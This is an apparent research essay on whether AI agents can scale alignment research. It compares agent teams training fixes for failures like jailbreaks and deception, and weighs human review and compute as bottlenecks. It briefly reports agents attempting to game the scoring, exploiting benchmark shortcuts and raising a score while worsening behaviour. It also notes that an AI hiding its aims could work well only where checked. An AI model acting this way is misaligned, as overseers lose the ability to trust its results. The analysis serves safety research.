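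Much of that generality seems to come from using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of that gap. The same method widened the gap by 12% on one related benchmark and closed only 2% of it on another, although it closed 69% on a fourth. They then ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change from each team's winning method on the benchmarks the team had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

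Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a near-production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. In April, the researchers had carried a method from tiny models to a large one. This time the agent searched directly on the model it was meant to fix, which probably explains some of the difference from the April result. The 65% covers only the ten failures in the study, and the agent was optimizing for the same audit that measured its result. Anthropic's full training also has to serve many other aims.

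### Agents compared with experienced researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had all written a paper on one of the ten failures and had done technical AI safety work for at least a year (2.5 years on average). They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The research team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

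The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The average for the other four was 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. Anthropic's chart for deception compares the agents' 85%, an average over several runs, with 20% for the average human idea. The agents beat the best human idea on deception by only about 20%, and the two methods used nearly the same mechanism. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly.

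The agents' cost advantage is much clearer. An AAR costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A team of five running for the full 48 hours costs up to $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's time. The $4 excludes GPUs, which April's $22 an hour included. GPU costs are modest on small models, where training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, but not on larger ones. Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, each with twelve agents that had eight GPUs apiece. At that scale, each search would use about 16,000 GPU-hours over a full week.

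AI agents reduce the work of checking research less than the work of producing it. The agents produced 1,601 methods in the main runs, too many for people to check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues relied on the short papers and on AI monitors. The monitors flagged 39 methods for attempts to game the scoring, none of which won. In April, Wen and colleagues still found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing solutions would have. If that holds, judgment per test need not double the way it did in the model's pessimistic case. But these problems could be scored automatically, and both groups expect harder cases, including problems without a benchmark.

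Returns within one problem also diminished quickly. Across the ten main runs, the agents reached on average about 80% of their final score within the first quarter of the methods they tried. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions improved on it. Audits of methods from different points on the leaderboard suggest that late gains may matter even less than they seem. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner, and on deception it did as well as the winner. That comparison covers only two failures and four methods for each.

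This is the August study's most useful result for choosing between breadth and depth. If 80% of the gain comes from the first quarter of the attempts, a laboratory could divide the same agent time among four problems and get most of the available gain on each. The advantage would shrink if people had to prepare benchmarks for every new problem by hand.

### Where the agents converged

Chen and colleagues found that agents working on the same failure mostly ended up using the same training method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For seven of the ten failures, at least 88% of the methods used the same type of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature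 on each failure. The 30-minute budget also limited the choice of methods. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, which takes too long to fit in that time.

The agents did sometimes change methods. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once preference optimization was giving better scores.

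To track diversity, Chen and colleagues sorted methods into seven to ten families for each failure and calculated entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. On average, diversity stayed at about half its maximum and drifted slightly downwards while the best score kept rising. They conclude that how broadly the agents explore does not correlate with how well they do. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the best score so far can only rise or stay level, so it would climb alongside flat diversity whether or not diversity helped. Most of the gains came early, when many runs were still exploring, and most of the runs that collapsed onto one mechanism did so after that. This pattern fits a benefit from early exploration, but it also fits a search that finds the easy improvements first.

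Their experiments with human guidance are better evidence. They gave agents in 30 runs a human-written idea as a starting point and let agents in 30 other runs choose their own direction. The agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally.

On jailbreaks, they also tested whether starting with more varied ideas would help. Seven teams of five agents received no human idea, seven received one shared idea, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a window of eleven methods in which ten belong to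 the same family. The teams given no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues then required the agents to try more novel methods. In two runs, a Claude model with web search rated each proposal's novelty by how surprising it was, and the agents could test only proposals that scored above 60 out of 100. For sycophancy, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64, and the share of the gap it closed rose from 23% to 34%. For power seeking, novelty rose from 42 to 66, but the share of the gap closed stayed at 41%.

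In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training at all. So compared with the ordinary method for sycophancy, the novel one raised the score the agents were working on but worsened the behaviour people care about. With one run per failure, it's hard to know how often that would happen.

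### Why the two studies disagree about diversity

The April study suggests that spreading agents across different directions matters a great deal, and the August study suggests that it hardly matters.

| | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents received | Vague directions, one per agent | Full written ideas from researchers |
| Literature survey before starting | No | Yes, in guided and unguided runs |
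| What the agents optimized | One score on one dataset | Three to five benchmarks combined |
| Diversity with varied starts | Stayed high | Higher at first, gone after about 20 methods |
| Effect on final score | Clearly higher | None that they could detect |
| Teams in each condition | One | Seven on jailbreaks, 30 runs each in the wider test |

The type of direction is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves an agent with many ideas to try. A fully written method gives it only one thing to test, and after that nothing keeps it from switching to whichever method leads the ranking. The trials that Wen and colleagues ran during development fit this explanation, because specific ideas prepared in advance also gave worse results there and did not prevent crowding. Specific ideas were therefore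 poor starting points in both studies. Only the April study tested vague directions, so the August results don't contradict its main finding. One weakness in this explanation is that Claude wrote the specific ideas in April, while people wrote those in August.

The literature review could also explain some of the difference. In August every agent read the same survey, so unguided agents already had a range of published methods to choose from, and a human idea added little. The survey may also have pulled all of them towards the most popular technique. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison can't show whether human ideas help in general, because guided and unguided agents read the same literature.

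In one sycophancy run, the researchers removed both the survey and internet access, and the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% for agents that had the survey but no internet. Each condition was run only once, and agents with both the survey and the internet closed only 23.3%, which suggests the numbers are noisy. The survey probably helps performance, but its effect on the diversity of ideas is unknown because the researchers did not compare diversity in these runs.

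The number of benchmarks may matter because the scores are combined with a geometric mean, so one weak benchmark can pull the total to zero. An unusual idea that does very well on two benchmarks and fails on the third then looks worthless, while a familiar method that helps a little on all three rises on the leaderboard and attracts imitators. In the sycophancy runs, one benchmark barely moved under ordinary fine-tuning, and it decided the total. Agents with a single score, as in April, have more ways to succeed, including ways that fit one dataset and fail elsewhere. Chen and colleagues could have tested this with their single-benchmark teams on jailbreaks, but they examined whether the winning methods generalised, not how varied the ideas were.

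Chance is also a serious possible explanation for some of the gap, because April had only one directed and one undirected team. Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same condition could change the score by more than removing part of the set-up did. The August comparisons are better replicated, so they deserve more weight on the narrow question of whether specific human ideas help. An experiment with several jailbreak teams given vague directions and several given none would settle most of the disagreement.

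### Convergence in other automated research

Researchers who use agents for machine learning outside alignment have found similar crowding. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes "exploration collapse", in which agents propose varied ideas early on, then fall back on adjusting settings and combining models once they find something that works. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) explains that agents come to favour a narrowing set of changes because those changes reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

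Identical instructions reduce the variety of agents' proposals. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measures variety as an effective number of distinct groups of proposals, which is the number of equally common groups that would give the same entropy. Ten agents working in parallel from the same prompt produced only about 41 effective groups, which the paper attributes to the shared prompt. This supports the April finding that agents need different starting points, since running more copies added little variety.

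Sharing results also leads agents to explore similar options. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), which covers 10,000 experiments, measured how differently two agents explored. The measure jumped to 0.48 when the second agent started, then fell to about 0.13 as both converged on the same model component. The paper attributes the fall to their shared leaderboard. Overall diversity recovered after the system set aside a budget for exploring less popular options.

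Agents kept apart can also get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task stalled at different scores, each exploring a different set of ideas, and that considerable extra compute did not close the gaps. They periodically copied an agent's work into several branches, cleared each branch's conversation history, let the branches run, and continued from the best one. On 13 tasks with equal compute, this beat the best of several independent runs by 44% on a normalized score. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a smaller gain, about 10% on average across four tasks, for a team of four agents that share progress and also forget.

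Limiting what agents remember between rounds does not seem to be enough to keep a team's ideas varied. The August agents started every round with a fresh session and a short file of notes, and they still converged. They also read the same leaderboard at the start of each round, which may have undone the effect of the fresh sessions. Removing the leaderboard could worsen results, however. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard in one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though a difference of this size could be noise.

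A filter that checks ideas one at a time, like the one in the August novelty runs, cannot by itself ensure that the ideas are diverse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. Detecting that requires a measure of the whole pool, such as entropy. Agents are also poor judges of how new their own ideas are. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard learning rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

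### Methods within one problem

Both studies varied the methods that agents tried on one problem at a time, not the number of alignment agendas, and someone had already chosen the problem and how to score it. The eleven families of methods in the April study are all ways of learning from a weak teacher, which is one part of scalable oversight. Nearly all the methods in the August study retrain a model until it behaves better on tests, so they belong to iterative alignment.

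Entropy across method families is therefore a poor measure of breadth. A team could reach the maximum entropy in the August study and still depend entirely on the assumption that good behaviour in tests reflects good behaviour elsewhere. These experiments also do not test whether copies of one model make the same mistakes across different agendas.

The August study's closest test of breadth compared runs that allowed agents different methods. Chen and colleagues restricted one run on sycophancy to ordinary fine-tuning but let the agents build any training data. Those agents proposed more methods than the agents in any of the comparison runs, but closed only 4.5% of the gap. When the rules allowed one additional mechanism, which keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no restriction on methods, it reached 26.4%. Allowing a different kind of method helped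 much more than searching harder among the methods already allowed. The comparison covers only one type of failure, with one run per condition, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen with whole agendas.

Agents choosing between agendas would also lack the common score that made both studies work. Within one problem, agents could read the leaderboard and abandon what wasn't working. PGR and the share of a safety gap closed are both fractions of a gap, but the gaps are unrelated, so a laboratory couldn't compare a PGR of 0.97 in one agenda with 82% of a safety gap closed in another to decide which agenda deserves another month.

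A laboratory that wanted to test 15 agendas this way would need people to build a separate score for each. For the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered, and each failure needed several benchmarks. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into removing shortcuts from their datasets, but the agents still found some that nobody had anticipated.

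## Human judgment as the scarce input

The 600 hours of judgment that the example laboratory spent on each agenda include choosing directions, designing measures of progress and checking results. Choosing directions continues after an agenda starts, because someone has to decide whether to keep, redirect or stop it.

### How each job grows

The work of choosing agendas grows with the number of proposals. Suppose a laboratory's staff spend 1,500 hours a year choosing 15 agendas from 60 proposals, or 25 hours per proposal. If agents draft 600 proposals, the same people have two and a half hours for each. The work grows faster if the laboratory wants breadth, because someone has to compare each agenda's assumptions with those of every other agenda. That takes 105 comparisons for 15 agendas and 435 for 30.

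Designing measures takes a roughly fixed amount of human effort per agenda, as choosing benchmarks took a roughly fixed amount per failure in Anthropic's August study. Some of this effort grows with output, though, because agents that search harder find more loopholes in a score, which people then have to close.

The amount of checking people must do grows with both the number of agendas and the output of each. If agents run twice as many agendas and produce ten times as many results in each, people have twenty times as many results to check.

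Suppose the 600 hours of judgment per agenda consist of 100 for choosing, 200 for measures and 300 for checking, and the laboratory still has 9,000 hours a year.

| Output per agenda | Choosing | Measures | Checking | Total hours | Enough judgment for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before AI agents | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 15 agendas |
| Doubled, people check everything | 100 | 200 | 600 | 900 | 10 |
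| Tripled, people check everything | 100 | 200 | 900 | 1,200 | 7 |
| Tenfold, people check everything | 100 | 200 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 2 |
| Tenfold, people check the best tenth | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 15 |

If the output doubles, the laboratory can run only 10 agendas, the same number as before it had agents, which cancels the gain from cheap labor. In the last row, people read only the most promising tenth of the results, and the laboratory can run 15 agendas again. Whether that is safe depends on how well something other than a person can pick out that tenth.

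### Trying many things instead of choosing well

Leike doesn't think a lack of taste has to hold up automated research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests letting models try lots of things, including many that a researcher with better taste would have ruled out, then filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Developers could also train models on examples of good taste. If none of this works, he still expects researchers to get far more done once agents do all the engineering, because his team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions based on taste.

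His proposal has people judge experiments after they are run instead of before. This is often worthwhile, because someone looking at fifty finished pilots has evidence that nobody had when the pilots were only ideas. But it also moves work from choosing experiments to checking them, which is the work that grows fastest.

Leike doesn't say what fraction of a researcher's time taste takes. If it were 5% and agents did everything else, the same researchers could run up to 20 times as many projects. But the other 95% may include designing measures and checking results as well as engineering. If taste, designing measures and checking results together take 25% of a researcher's time and agents do the rest, the limit is four times as many projects, or fewer if agents' work takes longer to check than a colleague's.

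Filtering also needs a criterion. In Anthropic's August study the criterion was a score, so software could rank 1,601 methods. Where no score exists, someone has to read the findings, which is much harder for some kinds of research than for others.

### Research that is easy or hard to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear quantitative metric improved. In "normal science," evaluators ask whether an experimental result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. He includes mathematics here because it has strong methods of checking. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle questions, so people have to think them through. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political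 debate.

Checking is harder in normal science than with metrics, and hardest in conceptual research, because the reviewer has less and less to compare a claim with. A good metric, once built, takes almost no effort to apply to each new result, and everyone who applies it gets the same answer. In normal science, other groups can repeat an experiment, but they need expertise to see which alternative explanations it leaves open. A reviewer of a conceptual argument has little besides their own reasoning, which may fail at the same step as the author's. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields than in science.

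Alignment research includes all three kinds, often within one agenda. Control researchers can score their safeguards against automated attackers. They also have to find out why a safeguard failed, which is normal science. And they have to argue that the attackers are as resourceful as a real misaligned model would be, which no experiment on today's models can fully settle.

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science and is optimistic about automating that part. Automated empirical researchers could then test and improve ways of evaluating the rest. He points out that evaluation doesn't have to delay research, since people could examine automated work while it continues and step in only when they find a problem. Leike would go further and turn more of the field into scored problems.

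Both views fit established agendas best. In a field without agreed methods, a new agenda often starts as a conceptual argument, long before anyone has a metric for it. A laboratory that expands beyond the established agendas is therefore likely to add ones that need more judgment than those it already runs. The average of 600 hours per agenda would then rise as the laboratory added agendas, even if agents' output stayed the same.

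### Long shots and false positives

In the search model, Pandora sees exactly what is in each box. Real checks reject some agendas that work and pass some that don't.

Suppose a check passes 90% of the agendas that work and 10% of those that don't, and 5% of all agendas work. Of 1,000 agendas, 50 work and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 that don't work, 95 pass. In total, 140 agendas pass, and only 45 of them, about 32%, work.

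If only 1% of 1,000 agendas work, 9 of the 10 that work pass, along with 99 of the 990 that don't, so only about 8% of the agendas that pass actually work. People have to look closely at 12 agendas that passed to find one that works, compared with about 3 when 5% work.

This affects how many agendas are worth pursuing because the ones that cheaper tests added in the search model had only a 1% to 6% chance of success, and we learn little from a pass when success is that unlikely.

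When only 1% of agendas work, a check that passed every working agenda would raise the share of passed agendas that work only from 8% to 9%. Passing fewer failures helps much more. To keep that share at 32%, the check can pass no more than about 2% of failures, a fifth of the previous rate.

Comparing costs leads to the same conclusion. Suppose again that a success is worth 100 and a test costs 1, but each agenda that passes also needs an expert follow-up, which costs 20 and reveals whether the agenda works. The test is then worth running only if the agenda has at least about a 4% chance of success, up from 1% without the follow-up. This removes more than half of the benefit of cheaper tests. If the test passes only 2% of the agendas that would fail, the minimum chance falls to about 2%.

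Leike's replication step can supply some of the extra strictness. If false passes happen purely by chance and each agenda has to pass the check twice, about 81% of the apparent successes are real when 5% of agendas work, and 45% when 1% work. But a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing will reward it again in every replication. If half of the false passes come from such flaws, those shares fall to 45% and 13%. More replications would barely raise them, so the laboratory would need a different check.

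### Agents with an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to supply the judgment themselves. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how a language model's possible personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables have drifted beyond what a model can handle.

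Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews, hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and fixing crashing machines. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed at all three judgment jobs. They could propose directions, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents relied on hand-picked examples and artificial data for their measures, and the author grading the personas paper called one measure "weak and potentially circular".

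Checking went wrong in a less obvious way. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts but listed them alongside minor complaints. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach.

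Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, as one would expect if judgment limited their work more than labor did. Their early tests also show a risk in Leike's proposal. When agents discard good ideas after weak tests, nobody checks for these false negatives, because people look only at the ideas that survive. If the tests miss half of the agendas that work, the example laboratory's chance of at least one success from 15 agendas falls from 54% to 32%, about the same as running 7 agendas with perfect tests.

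Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results when a person would have kept looking. Repeating the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, although that agent found more realistic data and spent its whole model budget in just over two days. The failures are consistent enough to count against leaving agents alone with an open question, but they are weaker evidence about agents whose human supervisor reads a progress report each morning and tells them to go back.

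### Review under pressure in software companies

Software developers adopted AI agents earlier than most researchers, so their records show what happens to checking when output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

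By April 2026, output per developer had doubled. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

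The supply of careful review in this company behaved as if it were fixed, but that didn't limit output, because people merged the extra changes and looked at each one less closely. A laboratory might do the same with alignment agendas, so the strict model above, in which each agenda gets all the judgment it needs or doesn't run, may be wrong in practice. The laboratory could run 30 agendas with enough judgment for 15 and know much less about whether each one worked. The false-positive figures show the harm in this, since lighter checking probably passes more failures at the same time as the laboratory adds more agendas that are unlikely to work.

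He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, and bug fixes were no more likely to follow AI-written changes than new features were. Much of the earlier review may therefore have been unnecessary. But these short-term measures miss slow-growing defects, and the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on tool budgets. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, which complicates estimates of the effect of adoption, but the review figures describe the whole company and don't depend on those estimates.

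Review is also light in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review, and that those from contributors who didn't own the code went through faster than those from core members. Reviewing AI-written code may take people longer when they do it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. He et al. found no extra rounds when they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

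### From code to releases

Checking is only one of the steps between writing code and having something useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of the gain from AI tools in the early steps carries through to finished software. Across three generations of tools, developers' commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work unattended, because they can't publish releases themselves.

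To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, mostly human. If AI multiplies the input to a stage by A while human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra input makes up for missing human effort. Extra input can largely make up for it when σ is above 1, but when σ is near 0, the scarcer of the two determines output, as in the example laboratory.

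With Demirer and colleagues' best-fit values, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, doubling the input to a stage raises its output by 43%. A tenfold increase in input raises output by 59%, and so does an unlimited increase. After a second stage with the same values, the gain from a tenfold increase falls to 32%. These numbers are based on autocomplete, the earliest tool, and on the assumption that every stage works alike. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the estimates suggestive.

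Newer tools did better than the formula predicts because agents that open pull requests also do some of the work that follows. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of the process as AI improves.

More app releases did not bring more use. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are worse or users have no more attention to give. A lab that starts many more alignment agendas could see the same pattern if its researchers can absorb only so many new findings.

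### How far the software evidence applies to alignment

Some of it applies directly, because alignment researchers also write and review code. Otherwise, the fields differ in ways that have opposite implications.

After software is released, programs crash, customers complain, and developers undo bad changes. He and colleagues could look for a drop in quality because these events leave records. An alignment method that works only on today's models leaves no record of failure until more capable models arrive. Light review is therefore more dangerous in alignment than in most software, and flat error rates at one company are weak evidence that it would be safe in alignment research.

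Researchers searching for one good method, however, can ignore hundreds of failed attempts, provided they can recognise the good one. A company has to maintain every change it merges, so each one needs some care. This difference makes Leike's proposal more plausible for research than for a shared codebase, and it is a reason not to apply the elasticity of 0.25 to alignment. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields.

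The two findings most likely to carry over to alignment research are that careful human review grows much more slowly than AI output and that organizations under pressure review less. The loss from reviewing less is probably small for scored problems, as in Anthropic's two studies, and large for conceptual ones, for which nobody has a comparable measurement.

### Can AI supply the judgment?

AI already does some of the checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed more pull requests than people did within months of the new target. Kirgis and colleagues see promise in AI review because the AI reviewers rejected papers that deserved rejection. A reviewer that reliably recognises good research could also serve as a training signal for research agents.

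But both of those papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything, which would avoid false positives but make them useless as a check. The reviewers were also too lenient. They mostly returned a "Weak Reject" for work that the experts rejected outright, and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

Human reviewers are less consistent than one might expect. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI reviewer can therefore be useful without being perfect, but people need to know how often it is wrong.

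Checking whether an AI reviewer is reliable takes human judgment. To be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 2% of failures, people would need to give it about 150 known failures and see it reject them all. If each failure takes two hours to establish, the test takes 300 hours, as much as checking one agenda for a year in the example. The laboratory could then use the reviewer on many agendas of the same kind, but a new kind would need new test cases. For the most conceptual agendas, there may be few known failures and no known successes. Carlsmith makes a related point about training, which is that alignment is a young field with few good examples and few experts to give feedback.

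Carlsmith also describes evaluating the AI system instead of each result. People would test it on research that they can check well and study how its behaviour carries over to research that they can't. The human effort needed then grows with the number of AI systems, which is far smaller than the number of results. But a system hiding its aims could do honest work wherever people can check it and poor work elsewhere. If one system does the research and the reviewing for every agenda, a mistake in its judgment could also affect all of them.

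Choosing research directions will probably be the last job to move to AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood that AI tools can clear bottlenecks in processes that aren't defined by technical or institutional knowledge. Much of the judgment in alignment depends on that kind of knowledge, such as having watched a similar agenda fail.

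In the example, AI help with only part of the judgment work would make compute the laboratory's limit instead of human judgment. If AI reviewers cut human checking from 300 hours per agenda to 30 and stay accurate, each agenda needs 330 hours of judgment, and the laboratory has enough for 27 agendas. If AI also cuts the design of measures from 200 hours to 20, the laboratory has enough judgment for 60. Its 400,000 GPU-hours support only 20 agendas in either case.

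## Compute as the scarce input

Labor can sometimes replace compute, so the example laboratory's limit of 20 agendas is not strict. A researcher with time to spare can try an idea on a smaller model first, skip runs whose results are predictable, or stop a run once the answer is clear. How much compute these habits save determines whether a laboratory with plenty of AI labor and a fixed supply of processors can keep adding agendas.

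### The elasticity of substitution

Demirer and colleagues' model of software production is built on a standard formula in economics, the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For compute and labor it reads:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is labor and α is the weight on compute. As in the software model, σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labor to compute by σ%. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

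Suppose compute and labor have equal weight and both start at 1. AI agents then raise labor to 100 while compute stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. Adding more labor could never raise it past 2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30, and it keeps growing without limit as labor increases. At σ = 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α), and output is 10.

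σ is hard to estimate from small changes in labor. Doubling labor raises output 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5, 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2. A laboratory that had just doubled its staff could hardly tell which value applied, although the three values lead to very different output with a hundred times the labor.

### Estimates for AI research

Most estimates come from a debate about whether AI systems could improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They inferred σ from how companies responded to prices, using the relation

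ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is headcount, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not cut back on them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

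The elasticity estimate of zero is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data. The second regression also has the same compute series on both sides, so its elasticity estimate depends only on how headcount moved with relative wages. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

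The ratio of one to three may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a "training" budget can include many runs that never lead to a released model.

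The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, compute and labor are mild complements rather than substitutes.

Without better data on AI, some economists use estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in US manufacturing, but argues that AI research is more flexible. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, and the manufacturing figures measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought's best guess puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. That guess rests on conversations with researchers and on the view that a low ceiling on progress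 is implausible, which a sceptic could reject.

| Basis of the estimate | σ | Output after a hundredfold rise in labor, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | about 35 |
| The same, from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | about 22 |
| The same, with other compute prices | 0.89 | about 7 |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | 1 |
| Forethought's best guess | 0.83 to 1 | 6 to 10 |
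| US manufacturing | 0.7 | about 4 |

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 1, that share is also the weight on compute. A hundredfold rise in labor with compute fixed then raises output 4.6-fold, compared with 10-fold if the two had equal weights.

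None of these figures comes from alignment research. Values a little below 1 are probably the safest to plan with, since both extremes depend on the same assumed series for research compute. At those values, extra labor keeps helping for a long time, but its added benefit falls steeply.

No newer work settles the question. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's 2025 findings "inconclusive". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) mentions experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

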